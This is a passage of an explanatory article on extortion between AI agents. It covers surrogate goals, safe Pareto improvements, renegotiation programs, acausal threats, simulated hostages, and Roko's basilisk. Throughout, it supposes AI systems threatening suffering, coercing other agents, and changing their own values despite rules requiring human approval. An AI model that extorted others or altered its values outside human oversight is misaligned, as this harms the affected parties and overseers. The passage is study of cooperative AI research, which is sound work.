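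V also has to base its choice on randomness that X can't predict when X commits to the threat, which is difficult for an agent with readable source code. If V's random numbers come from its own program, X can calculate them and threaten V only when V is going to pay. X would then get 120 units five times in six and 100 the rest of the time.

### Becoming a less attractive target

V can also change what X stands to gain or lose. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers counterthreats, which increase the extorter's losses from carrying out a threat. In the running example, X already loses everything in a war, so retaliating afterwards would add nothing to X's losses. V would have to punish X for making the threat, even after paying. X ends with 199 units if V pays, so X must lose more than 99 from the punishment for the threat to be unprofitable.

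An ally could protect the threatened agent by threatening the extortionist. In *The Blackmail Equation*, the Countess's brother, an Archduke, promises to shoot the Baron if he blackmails her. This works if the Baron takes the Archduke's promise as a fixed fact, as the Countess took the Baron's. The Archduke then has the superior position over the Baron, but somebody else might gain it over the Archduke.

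V might also split itself into separate agents that defend each other. Suppose ten of them hold 10 units each, and an attack on one would start the same ruinous war with all ten. If X demands 9 units from one of them, it risks 100 to gain 9, so it needs a chance of success above 91 per cent instead of slightly above 50. But if the agents don't help each other, X can threaten them one at a time. *Factors of extortion scenarios* says that splitting up might not work and that joining together might be better. It also suggests holding wealth in forms that are useless to an extorter, such as knowledge.

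### A harmless thing to threaten

All these defences try to stop X from making or profiting from a threat, whereas a *surrogate goal* limits the damage if X makes a threat and V refuses. V comes to care about something that doesn't matter to its original goals, in the hope that extorters will threaten that instead. A standard example is an agent that makes itself hate the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AIs. Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar.

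Suppose V makes itself hate a certain monument as much as it would hate losing all its units in a war. X would have to spend 99 of its own units to build it. Here are the results of each threat, judged by V's original goals:

| X threatens | V pays 99 | V refuses |
|---|---|---|
| War | 199, 1 | 0, 0 |
| The monument | 199, 1 | 1, 100 |

V is equally likely to give in whether X threatens it with war or with the monument. X prefers to threaten V with the monument because X keeps 1 unit if V refuses. If V gives in six times in ten, switching from war to the monument raises X's average payoff from 119.4 to 119.8 and V's, measured by its original values, from 0.6 to 40.6. V is no better off by its new values, since it now hates the monument as much as a war. The switch benefits whatever V cared about before, or the people who built V.

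The monument has to be expensive. Suppose V pays only four times in ten, and compare it with a platinum sphere that costs X 1 unit:

| X threatens | X's average |
|---|---|
| War | 79.6 |
| The monument, which costs 99 | 80.2 |
| The sphere, which costs 1 | 139 |

X gets 100 by leaving V alone, so it wouldn't threaten war or the monument, but it would threaten the sphere. By giving X a threat with so little downside, V would have caused extortion that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

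*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives a condition that prevents this, which it calls *concession equivalence*. V should be as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal that X would lose very slightly more by carrying out. V would then respond to the sphere as it would to a threat of real harm that X would lose equally little by carrying out, instead of treating it like a ruinous war. V doesn't have to hate spheres or monuments, as long as it can credibly commit to this response. If X isn't quite sure that V will respond this way, V can give in slightly more readily to surrogate threats to compensate X for the risk.

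*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) discusses how to give surrogate goals to agents built on language models. One version makes an agent give in less often to threats against its original goal, which encourages the other side to threaten the surrogate goal instead. But an incompetent extorter might threaten the original goal anyway, and the agent would then respond differently from how its owner wanted. The paper therefore tries to make agents respond in the same way to threats against either goal.

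The paper also contrasts surrogate goals with a commitment never to give in. A surrogate goal doesn't harm X, so X has less reason to resist it. V also doesn't have to work out how strong its bargaining position is. That makes a surrogate goal a useful precaution for an agent unsure whether to refuse.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are an example of a *safe Pareto improvement*. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022) studies changes that are sure to do this even if nobody knows how the parties' representatives will bargain.

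For example, suppose X and V send representatives to settle their dispute, with instructions that whenever the representatives would have gone to war, X and V will each destroy 50 of their own units instead. X and V design the representatives to dislike this as much as a war that leaves both sides with nothing, so to the representatives, the new game has the same structure as the old one. If they play games with the same structure in the same way, they will make the same threats and concessions as before. X and V now get (50, 50) whenever they would have got (0, 0), and every other result stays the same. X and V can see that this is an improvement without knowing how often a war would have happened.

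The general definition in DiGiovanni's agenda uses programs. Let **p** be the list of programs that the agents would originally have used, and let *f* be a rule that changes those programs. The rule is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every **p** in the set under consideration and every agent *i*,

*uᵢ*(*f*(**p**)) ≥ *uᵢ*(**p**),

where *uᵢ* is agent *i*'s payoff. The agents don't need to agree on a fair division to benefit from such a rule. X can keep demanding 99 and V can keep refusing, but their disagreement becomes less destructive.

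In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) study promises that others can check only after the event. One method is to play a substitute game and let its outcome decide what happens in the real one. People have occasionally done something similar, such as accepting the result of a duel between two armies' champions instead of fighting a battle.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé extended the idea to program games in 2024 with *renegotiation programs*, which read each other's code. A renegotiation program bargains as its owner originally intended, but if this leads to conflict and the other program also renegotiates, both propose a less harmful outcome and accept it if their proposals match. DiGiovanni's agenda gives the example of two AIs negotiating over what values to give a successor. One demands that half of the successor's values be its own, while the other demands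 80 per cent and threatens to set off a doomsday device if refused. After renegotiating, they might still fight for control, but without setting off the device.

The 2024 paper shows that, under certain assumptions about what the players believe, each will be willing to use a program that guarantees it at least its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes. An outcome is efficient if no player can gain without another losing. In the running example, the efficient outcomes range from (100, 100) to (199, 1). X's worst payoff in this range is 100 and V's is 1, so the guarantee is (100, 1).

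This is better for both than war, but it could be very bad for V if X knew about it before choosing whether to threaten. X would get 199 if V paid and 100 if V refused, so threatening would no longer carry any risk. The definition of a safe improvement takes the original programs as given, so V also has to ask whether X would have chosen the same program without the improvement.

### Why might X or V refuse the arrangement?

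Suppose that X and V agree to replace war with an outcome that gives each of them 50 units, but V can still choose how to respond to X's demand. V now refuses, because handing over 99 units would leave it with 1 and refusing gives it 50. X also gets 50, instead of the 199 it hoped for. X will therefore reject the arrangement unless V can prove that it will bargain as though war were still possible.

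V has a similar worry about X. If V would pay four times in ten, X would average 79.6 by threatening war, so it leaves V alone. With the substitute in place, X would average 109.6, so it makes the threat. V's average then drops from 100 to 30.4, even though the substitute makes every war less harmful.

DiGiovanni describes two conditions that might prevent such changes:

- Under *participation independence*, an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if the other side hadn't joined the arrangement.
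- Under *foreknowledge independence*, it makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't join.

X might satisfy only the first. Suppose it demands 99 units whether or not V joins, but only because it expects V to join. If it had known V wouldn't join, it would have demanded 50. X's demand doesn't depend on V's actual choice, but the prospect of a harmless war has still made X greedier. The agenda leaves open whether agents also need foreknowledge independence.

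Both conditions concern what X would have done in other circumstances, so V can't check them from X's final demand alone. V could offer the substitute only to an X that doesn't demand more from agents willing to use it. X would then have no reason to raise its demand, because it would lose the substitute. But V has to be able to verify that X meets this requirement, and X might base its demand on a crude fact about V, such as whether V uses these arrangements at all. DiGiovanni also says that one of the algorithms in the 2024 paper needs changing because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which encourages exploitation.

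X may also stay out of the arrangement. DiGiovanni imagines a hostile AI that expects a friendly one to back down and doesn't much mind fighting. The hostile AI rejects a procedure for avoiding war because the friendly AI might become bolder if it felt safe. A later post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists signalling aggressiveness as another obstacle. If X refuses to soften its threat, V may conclude that X is especially determined and give in.

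X and V may both want a substitute for war but disagree about which one. X would prefer (100, 1) to (50, 50), and V would prefer the reverse. If each insists on its favourite, they have another bargaining problem, and failing to solve it means war. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *selection problem*. In the 2024 paper's solution, agents propose whole sets of acceptable outcomes, limited to those that give the other side no more than it would get by conceding completely.

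Oesterheld has also identified what he calls a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements. Showing that an arrangement is better than the default doesn't show that an agent should choose it over every other option. If V pays six times in ten, the monument raises V's average from 0.6 units to 40.6. But V could have had 100 with a policy of refusing to pay, if X would have foreseen that policy and left V alone. A surrogate goal is most useful when V can't count on X to foresee its refusal.

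The Center published DiGiovanni's agenda in April 2026 to address such problems. The Center plans to test whether AI models endorse hasty commitments that would rule out safe improvements later, and to study when agents would agree to such improvements. It also plans to prepare AI systems to help with the research, although DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject. One concern is that developers might rule out surrogate goals by accident. For example, they might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and then a war between AIs might leave no humans to approve the change.

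DiGiovanni says surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. If V first commits to a demand and then arranges for X to threaten something harmless, it may have set the demand without worrying about the consequences. X also has to be free to change its threat. If its program already commits it to go to war if V refuses, and doesn't allow for substitutes, X will ignore the monument and go to war.

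## Could agents that never interact extort each other?

The defences above assume that X and V will meet one day. Suppose instead that they are too far apart for any signal ever to pass between them. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Acausal Trade* describes cooperation between such agents, in which each predicts what the other wants and does it, perhaps without any direct evidence that the other exists. Extortion would have to work similarly.

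### What the threat requires

X's threat can work only if all of these conditions hold:

- V exists, and X can predict what V will do.
- V can predict that X exists, what X wants, and what X will do if V refuses.
- X can do something in its own region that V would hate to have happen anywhere.
- V can do something in its own region that X would value from a distance.

An agent that cares only about its own surroundings can neither make such a threat nor suffer from one.

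Here is an invented universe that meets every condition. The laws of nature allow only two kinds of AI, and there is one of each. X wants as many copper spheres as possible, wherever they are. V plants gardens, and hates suffering wherever it occurs. Both run short programs that anyone who understands the laws of nature could write down, so each knows all about the other. Each has 100 units of resources. X adopts this rule: "Work out what V will do. If V turns 99 units into spheres, make spheres here. Otherwise, spend everything creating creatures that suffer." V considers the suffering X could create with 100 units as bad as losing 100 units of gardens.

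| | X's region | V's region | Result (X, V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X makes no threat | 100 units of spheres | 100 units of gardens | 100, 100 |
| X threatens and V pays | 100 units of spheres | 99 units of spheres, 1 of gardens | 199, 1 |
| X threatens and V refuses | 100 units of suffering | 100 units of gardens | 0, 0 |

The payoffs are the same as before, but X can no longer wait to see whether V pays, so it has to act on its forecast alone. An X that knows only that most agents like V pay can't make this threat, because it can't tell whether V is one of them. Whether it harmed all of them or none, V would gain nothing by paying. Extorters that rely on such a crude rule of thumb, which gave an updateless V so much trouble earlier, therefore can't operate here.

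On the other hand, X may be able to do more harm with fewer resources. A war could destroy only what V had, but there is no such limit on how much V might hate what happens in X's region. If V considers the harm as bad as losing *H* units, it should consider paying 99 units only if the chance that payment would prevent the harm is above 99/*H*. That threshold is 99 per cent when *H* is 100, but slightly less than 1 per cent when *H* is 10,000. If X would use *c* units to do the harm, the threat is worth making when the chance that V pays is above *c*/(99 + *c*). When *c* is 10, that threshold is only about 9 per cent.

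### Agents that consider only physical effects

A CDT agent is easy to extort if X's ships are going to arrive, but it is immune if the two agents never interact. Nothing V builds can physically affect X, so by CDT's reasoning V would give up 99 units of gardens and prevent nothing. V therefore refuses, even if it is certain of X's rule. If X followed CDT, it wouldn't adopt the rule, since it can't affect V either.

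An EDT agent that has worked out X's rule pays, because paying is strong evidence that X is acting as the agent would like. An LDT agent considers whether X would have adopted the rule against an agent that refuses to pay, just as the LDT agent did in the case where X could reach it.

A CDT agent stays immune to this extortion even if it modifies itself, because its successor, Son-of-CDT, also ignores agents that it could never affect. In a LessWrong discussion of whether all superintelligent AIs would come to make acausal deals, a sceptic argued that an AI would be prone to this sort of extortion only if somebody designed it that way, and that it was unclear why anyone would.

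Manifund's *acausal safety fund a team to do research and interventions*, a funding proposal from a team that includes Oesterheld, seems to claim the opposite. It warns that AI systems acting on CDT would be open to acausal exploitation, and that handling acausal interactions badly could cost humanity all its resources. This is plausible if the agents will eventually meet, or if the AI might be in a simulation that somebody else controls. It isn't true of a CDT agent that is sure neither is the case.

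### A demand that nobody sends

One sceptic on LessWrong imagined an AI on Earth that suspects a superintelligence elsewhere in the multiverse is blackmailing it, and asked how the AI would know that the superintelligence existed or what it wanted. Without a message, V can't obey even if it wants to.

The best reply is that V can work out the demand for itself, as before, provided it knows that X wants spheres. Another participant suggested learning what a distant superintelligence wants by picking up on hints, as one does with a person who won't speak plainly. They advised against trying, because stories about bargaining with demons almost never end well. But a distant X can't send hints or demands, so V has to rely on deduction.

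These depend on knowing X's goals. In another discussion, someone who was worried about acausal extortion compared the problem to chess. Nobody can predict a strong chess program's exact moves, but anyone who knows the rules can predict that it will usually give up a pawn rather than a queen. Someone replied that people have a good theory of chess and a lot of experience with it, but have neither for the decisions of superintelligences.

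The comparison has another weakness. Most powerful agents plausibly want matter and energy, but V can't send X any. V has to know what X would like to exist in a place X will never see, and powerful agents are likely to differ on this. If X wants copper spheres and V makes bronze ones, V loses its gardens without satisfying X. The invented universe avoids this problem because it contains only one other kind of AI.

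### Extorters with opposite demands

The sceptic also asked why the AI on Earth should obey one superintelligence rather than another that wants something different. If V takes seriously every extorter that might exist, it will find some that would punish it for doing what others want.

The worried participant replied that these possibilities needn't be equally likely. An AI that wants to fill the universe with spherical water planets is more likely than one that wants exactly the reverse, since the reverse is a much more complicated goal. The AIs that one planet's history could produce are also a tiny sample of all possible minds, so their goals may be similar.

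This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the probabilities must cancel exactly. But they only have to come close. Let *p* be the chance that paying X prevents a harm of size *H*, and *r* the chance that paying provokes a harm of the same size from somebody else. Paying is worthwhile only if (*p* − *r*)*H* is more than 99. Suppose *H* is 10,000 and *p* is 3 per cent:

| Chance that paying provokes a rival | Expected harm avoided by paying | V's better choice |
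|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 200 | Pay |
| 2.5 per cent | 50 | Refuse |

V therefore has to estimate a small difference between two small probabilities, both of which concern minds it has never observed.

A rival extorter can also be any agent that wants V's units for something else, even if its goal isn't the reverse of X's, because V can't hand over 99 units twice. One participant compared giving in to paying Danegeld, the tribute that English kings gave Viking raiders, who then came back for more. Giving in to the most aggressive extorters encourages others to make their own demands.

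Extorters might avoid this competition by acting together. The worried participant suggested that all the AIs humanity might create have a common interest in people giving in to such threats. Someone replied that making one of these AIs more likely makes another less likely, so the AIs would disagree about what people should do. They would have to settle that disagreement without any contact before they could make a single demand of V.

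### Punishment that changes nothing

Suppose X predicts that V will refuse. X can either spend 100 units on suffering and end with 0, or make spheres and end with 100. V will never find out which X chose, and nobody else is watching. Why would X carry out the threat?

Schelling's answer applies here too. X binds itself in advance because a threat it wouldn't carry out can't frighten anyone.

But V then has to be able to tell an X that punishes from one that doesn't, and the two behave identically as long as V gives in. This is Yudkowsky's objection again, and it is strongest when the target is a human with only a rough model of a superintelligence. One participant recalled Nate Soares answering "Flatly: yes" when somebody asked in an earlier argument whether a superintelligence could push the chance of punishment below about one in 10²⁴.

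The worried participant wasn't sure that the target needed a detailed model. Yudkowsky had suggested cooperating with a paperclip-making AI from another universe in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and nobody could model that AI in detail. But the two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma are in the same position, so each can learn something about the other from its own reasoning. V isn't in X's position, so thinking about whether to pay gives it very little evidence about whether X would throw away 100 units.

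If V is a superintelligence too, it may be able to predict X well enough. The objection is also weaker when punishment takes few resources. If X can horrify V using 1 unit of resources, it saves almost nothing by bluffing, so V has less reason to suspect a bluff.

### Declining to think about extorters

One answer on LessWrong was that there is no objective fact about whether acausal extortion works, because it depends on what the target chooses to do. Extorters have a reason to threaten only the people who act on their thoughts about extorters. Somebody else argued that this kind of extortion works only on those who spend a lot of time working out who might want to extort them and then devote resources to helping the extorters. Few people do this, so there is little to gain by threatening people in general. The same person admitted that this is no comfort to someone who has made themselves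 a target, although an extorter would still need to pick that person out.

An extorter could respond, as before, by also punishing agents that never learned of the threat. Suppose X commits to this rule before it has finished predicting V, and would lose 10 units by punishing V. X gains on average if more than about one in eleven agents like V work out the threat and pay. So V's inattention protects V only if X can foresee that inattention before committing, or expects hardly any agents like V to pay.

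If V refuses to think about distant agents, it gives up any benefits of acausal trade, which also requires each agent to predict what distant agents want. A policy of refusing extortion would let V keep thinking about them, as long as V adopted it early enough. The Manifund team doesn't rely on either approach alone. Besides improving how AI systems reason about decisions, it might look for ways to stop them from learning or revealing harmful information about acausal interactions.

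### Copies held hostage

In another version of the threat, X runs a trillion copies of V, each with V's memories and each seeing what V sees, and punishes any copy that refuses to make spheres. V can't tell whether it is the original or a copy. The original runs the same program as the copies, so if they make spheres, it does too, and X gets real spheres in a region it can't reach.

This threat can work on a CDT agent, because if V is a copy, refusing physically causes its punishment. The threat is also easier to make convincing. Let *k* be the probability that V is a copy, and suppose V considers the punishment as bad as losing 100 units. Giving in loses V 99 units only if it is the original, since a copy's gardens aren't real. V therefore gives in if 100*k* is more than 99(1 − *k*), so *k* only has to be above 99/199 (slightly less than one half).

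V's estimate of the chance that it is a copy depends on how it weighs the possible worlds. Suppose V thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that X exists and has made the trillion copies. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, V first estimates which world it is in and then where it is in that world, so it puts its chance of being a copy at about one in a million. Under the *self-indication assumption*, V gives each possible world extra weight according to how many Vs it contains. The trillion copies then outweigh the million-to-one odds against X, and V is almost certain that it is a copy. Philosophers disagree about which assumption is right, but the hostage threat is much more dangerous to an agent that uses the self-indication assumption.

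Even that agent has to consider who else might be running copies of it. The sceptic pointed out that a second superintelligence could also have a trillion copies and want something different from them. Another participant thought most copies of humans might be run by simulators who like humans. Such simulators gain something just by running the copies, while an extorter would rather use the computing power for its own purposes.

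The copies also don't solve the problem of the missing message. X could tell them what it wants or leave hints in their world, but the original can't receive anything from X, so a copy that does is no longer in the original's position. As the sceptic explained, a V that really receives hints can conclude that it is in a simulation. It then faces ordinary coercion by whoever runs the simulation, which involves no acausal reasoning.

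X would gain nothing by giving the copies hints about what it wants. The copies that get hints might obey, but the original has seen no hint, so it keeps planting gardens. The copies' choices stay linked to the original's only if X leaves them as ignorant as the original, and then they have to guess what X wants.

The sceptic concluded that acausal dealings between universes are never rational, but accepted acausal reasoning in Newcomb's problem if the agent is a program and the predictor has a copy of it. The sceptic also accepted that if the simulated copies outnumber the original, the agent should take that into account. So the dispute is mostly about what V could know, and less about decision theory.

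### Norms instead of threats

Critch, who has proved some of the theorems about programs that reason about each other, thinks individual threats are the wrong thing to focus on. In his view, a civilisation that wants to deal with others it will never meet does better to provide what many of them would value, because all of them might reward it. It has no reason to concentrate on one partner, least of all a hostile one. These civilisations can also agree on norms and refuse certain kinds of trade altogether. Critch calls the resulting pattern *acausal normalcy* and thinks it would be much less strange than the stories about one-to-one deals.

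He argues that moral philosophy already resembles the search for such norms, since it consists of beings asking what beings like themselves ought to do. This sounds circular, but Critch points to a result called Payor's lemma, which is simpler than Löb's theorem. Let *x* be "everyone supports the norm", and let the arrow mean "if … then". The lemma states that if a system can prove □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, it can prove *x*. The proof takes six steps:

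1. By logic alone, *x* → (□*x* → *x*).
2. A proof of *x* therefore supplies a proof of □*x* → *x*. So □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*).
3. By assumption, □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*.
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □*x* → *x*.
5. The system has now proved □*x* → *x*, so □(□*x* → *x*).
6. Steps 3 and 5 give *x*.

Civilisations that support a norm on the condition described in step 3 can therefore all end up supporting it without simulating one another endlessly. But *x* could be any statement, including "everyone makes spheres for X", so the lemma doesn't determine which norm distant agents would settle on.

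Critch's candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin or a country's border. Respecting a boundary means getting consent from whoever is on the other side. On the largest scale, a civilisation would need another's consent before filling its surroundings with copies of itself or with other things it had designed. Critch expects wide agreement on this because living things depend on boundaries to exist.

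A norm against extortion could restrain X even though nobody can reach it. Suppose 200 distant civilisations would each make 1 unit of spheres for X, in return for something they value, as long as X doesn't extort anyone. If they all refuse to deal with extorters, X loses 200 units by threatening V and gains at most 99. This works only if the other civilisations can predict how X treats V, which is at least as hard as V's own task, and if X cares about losing their trade.

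One reader thought an all-powerful agent that knew its own strength would probably have no interest in cooperating, and expected that interest to decline gradually as power grows. Uncertainty about who is strongest would make powerful agents more willing to cooperate, but there is no reason to think it would exactly offset the difference in power. The worried participant in the other discussion thought superintelligences might agree on norms that protect only one another, and treat humans the way humans treat the microbes they kill with soap.

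Humans break many of these norms, and Critch strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't discover and obey them automatically. His argument makes a universe full of successful extorters look less likely, but it doesn't rule out V meeting an extorter in its calculations.

### How well can AI systems predict each other?

Everything in the strict case depends on prediction, and researchers have begun to study prediction in acausal settings for AI systems. In *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, Chan (2025) studies agents that influence each other without communication or any other causal action, and suggests that such interactions could matter a great deal. In a mixed-motive setting, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. X and V are in one, since both would rather X didn't spend its units on suffering, but they disagree about who should make spheres.

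A LessWrong comment on experiments with language models warns against reading too much into a model's willingness to cooperate with others that reason as it does. Different models also need abilities beyond this willingness, possibly quite advanced ones, to cooperate without contact. A model that lacks them and expects the others to cooperate may be exploited, and the comment mentions some evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5 has this weakness.

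*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (2026) presents a method for predicting how a model will behave in new scenarios after observing it in only 5 to 10 others. The predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the model's behaviour (an average R² of 0.51, and 0.70 at best). This accuracy is useful for testing an AI before release, but it is far below the near-certainty V needs when *H* is 100. X and V also can't observe each other in any scenario.

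X has another reason for caution. In the experiments, different families of models responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational, so X might learn very little from knowing that V is "rational". However, the models cooperated as readily with a stranger as with a copy of themselves when they believed the other's choices were correlated with their own. An agent like that might take a distant stranger's likely choices seriously if somebody persuaded it that the correlation was real.

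According to the undated Manifund proposal, AI systems are bad at reasoning about decision theory and will probably remain worse at it than at prediction or persuasion. Models have improved quickly, so the first claim may no longer hold. If the second claim is right, an AI might become able to work out a distant extorter's threat before it can decide well how to respond.

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known alleged case of acausal extortion is Roko's basilisk, the vengeful future AI mentioned earlier, named after the LessWrong user who proposed it in 2010. It might punish people by tormenting simulations of them. It falls slightly short of the strict case because what people do now can physically affect which AI gets built. It meets the conditions about values, since people could do something the AI wants and the AI could do something they hate. It fails the conditions about prediction in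 both directions. People can't model the AI well enough to tell whether it would punish anyone or only let them think so, and the AI may not have detailed enough records of their minds to tell how they would have responded to its threat. People also don't know which of many possible AIs to help, or which actions would help it. Once the AI exists, punishing people can't change whether they helped. One LessWrong commenter put the chance that such an AI would resurrect and torture them at about one in ten billion, give or take a factor of a hundred.
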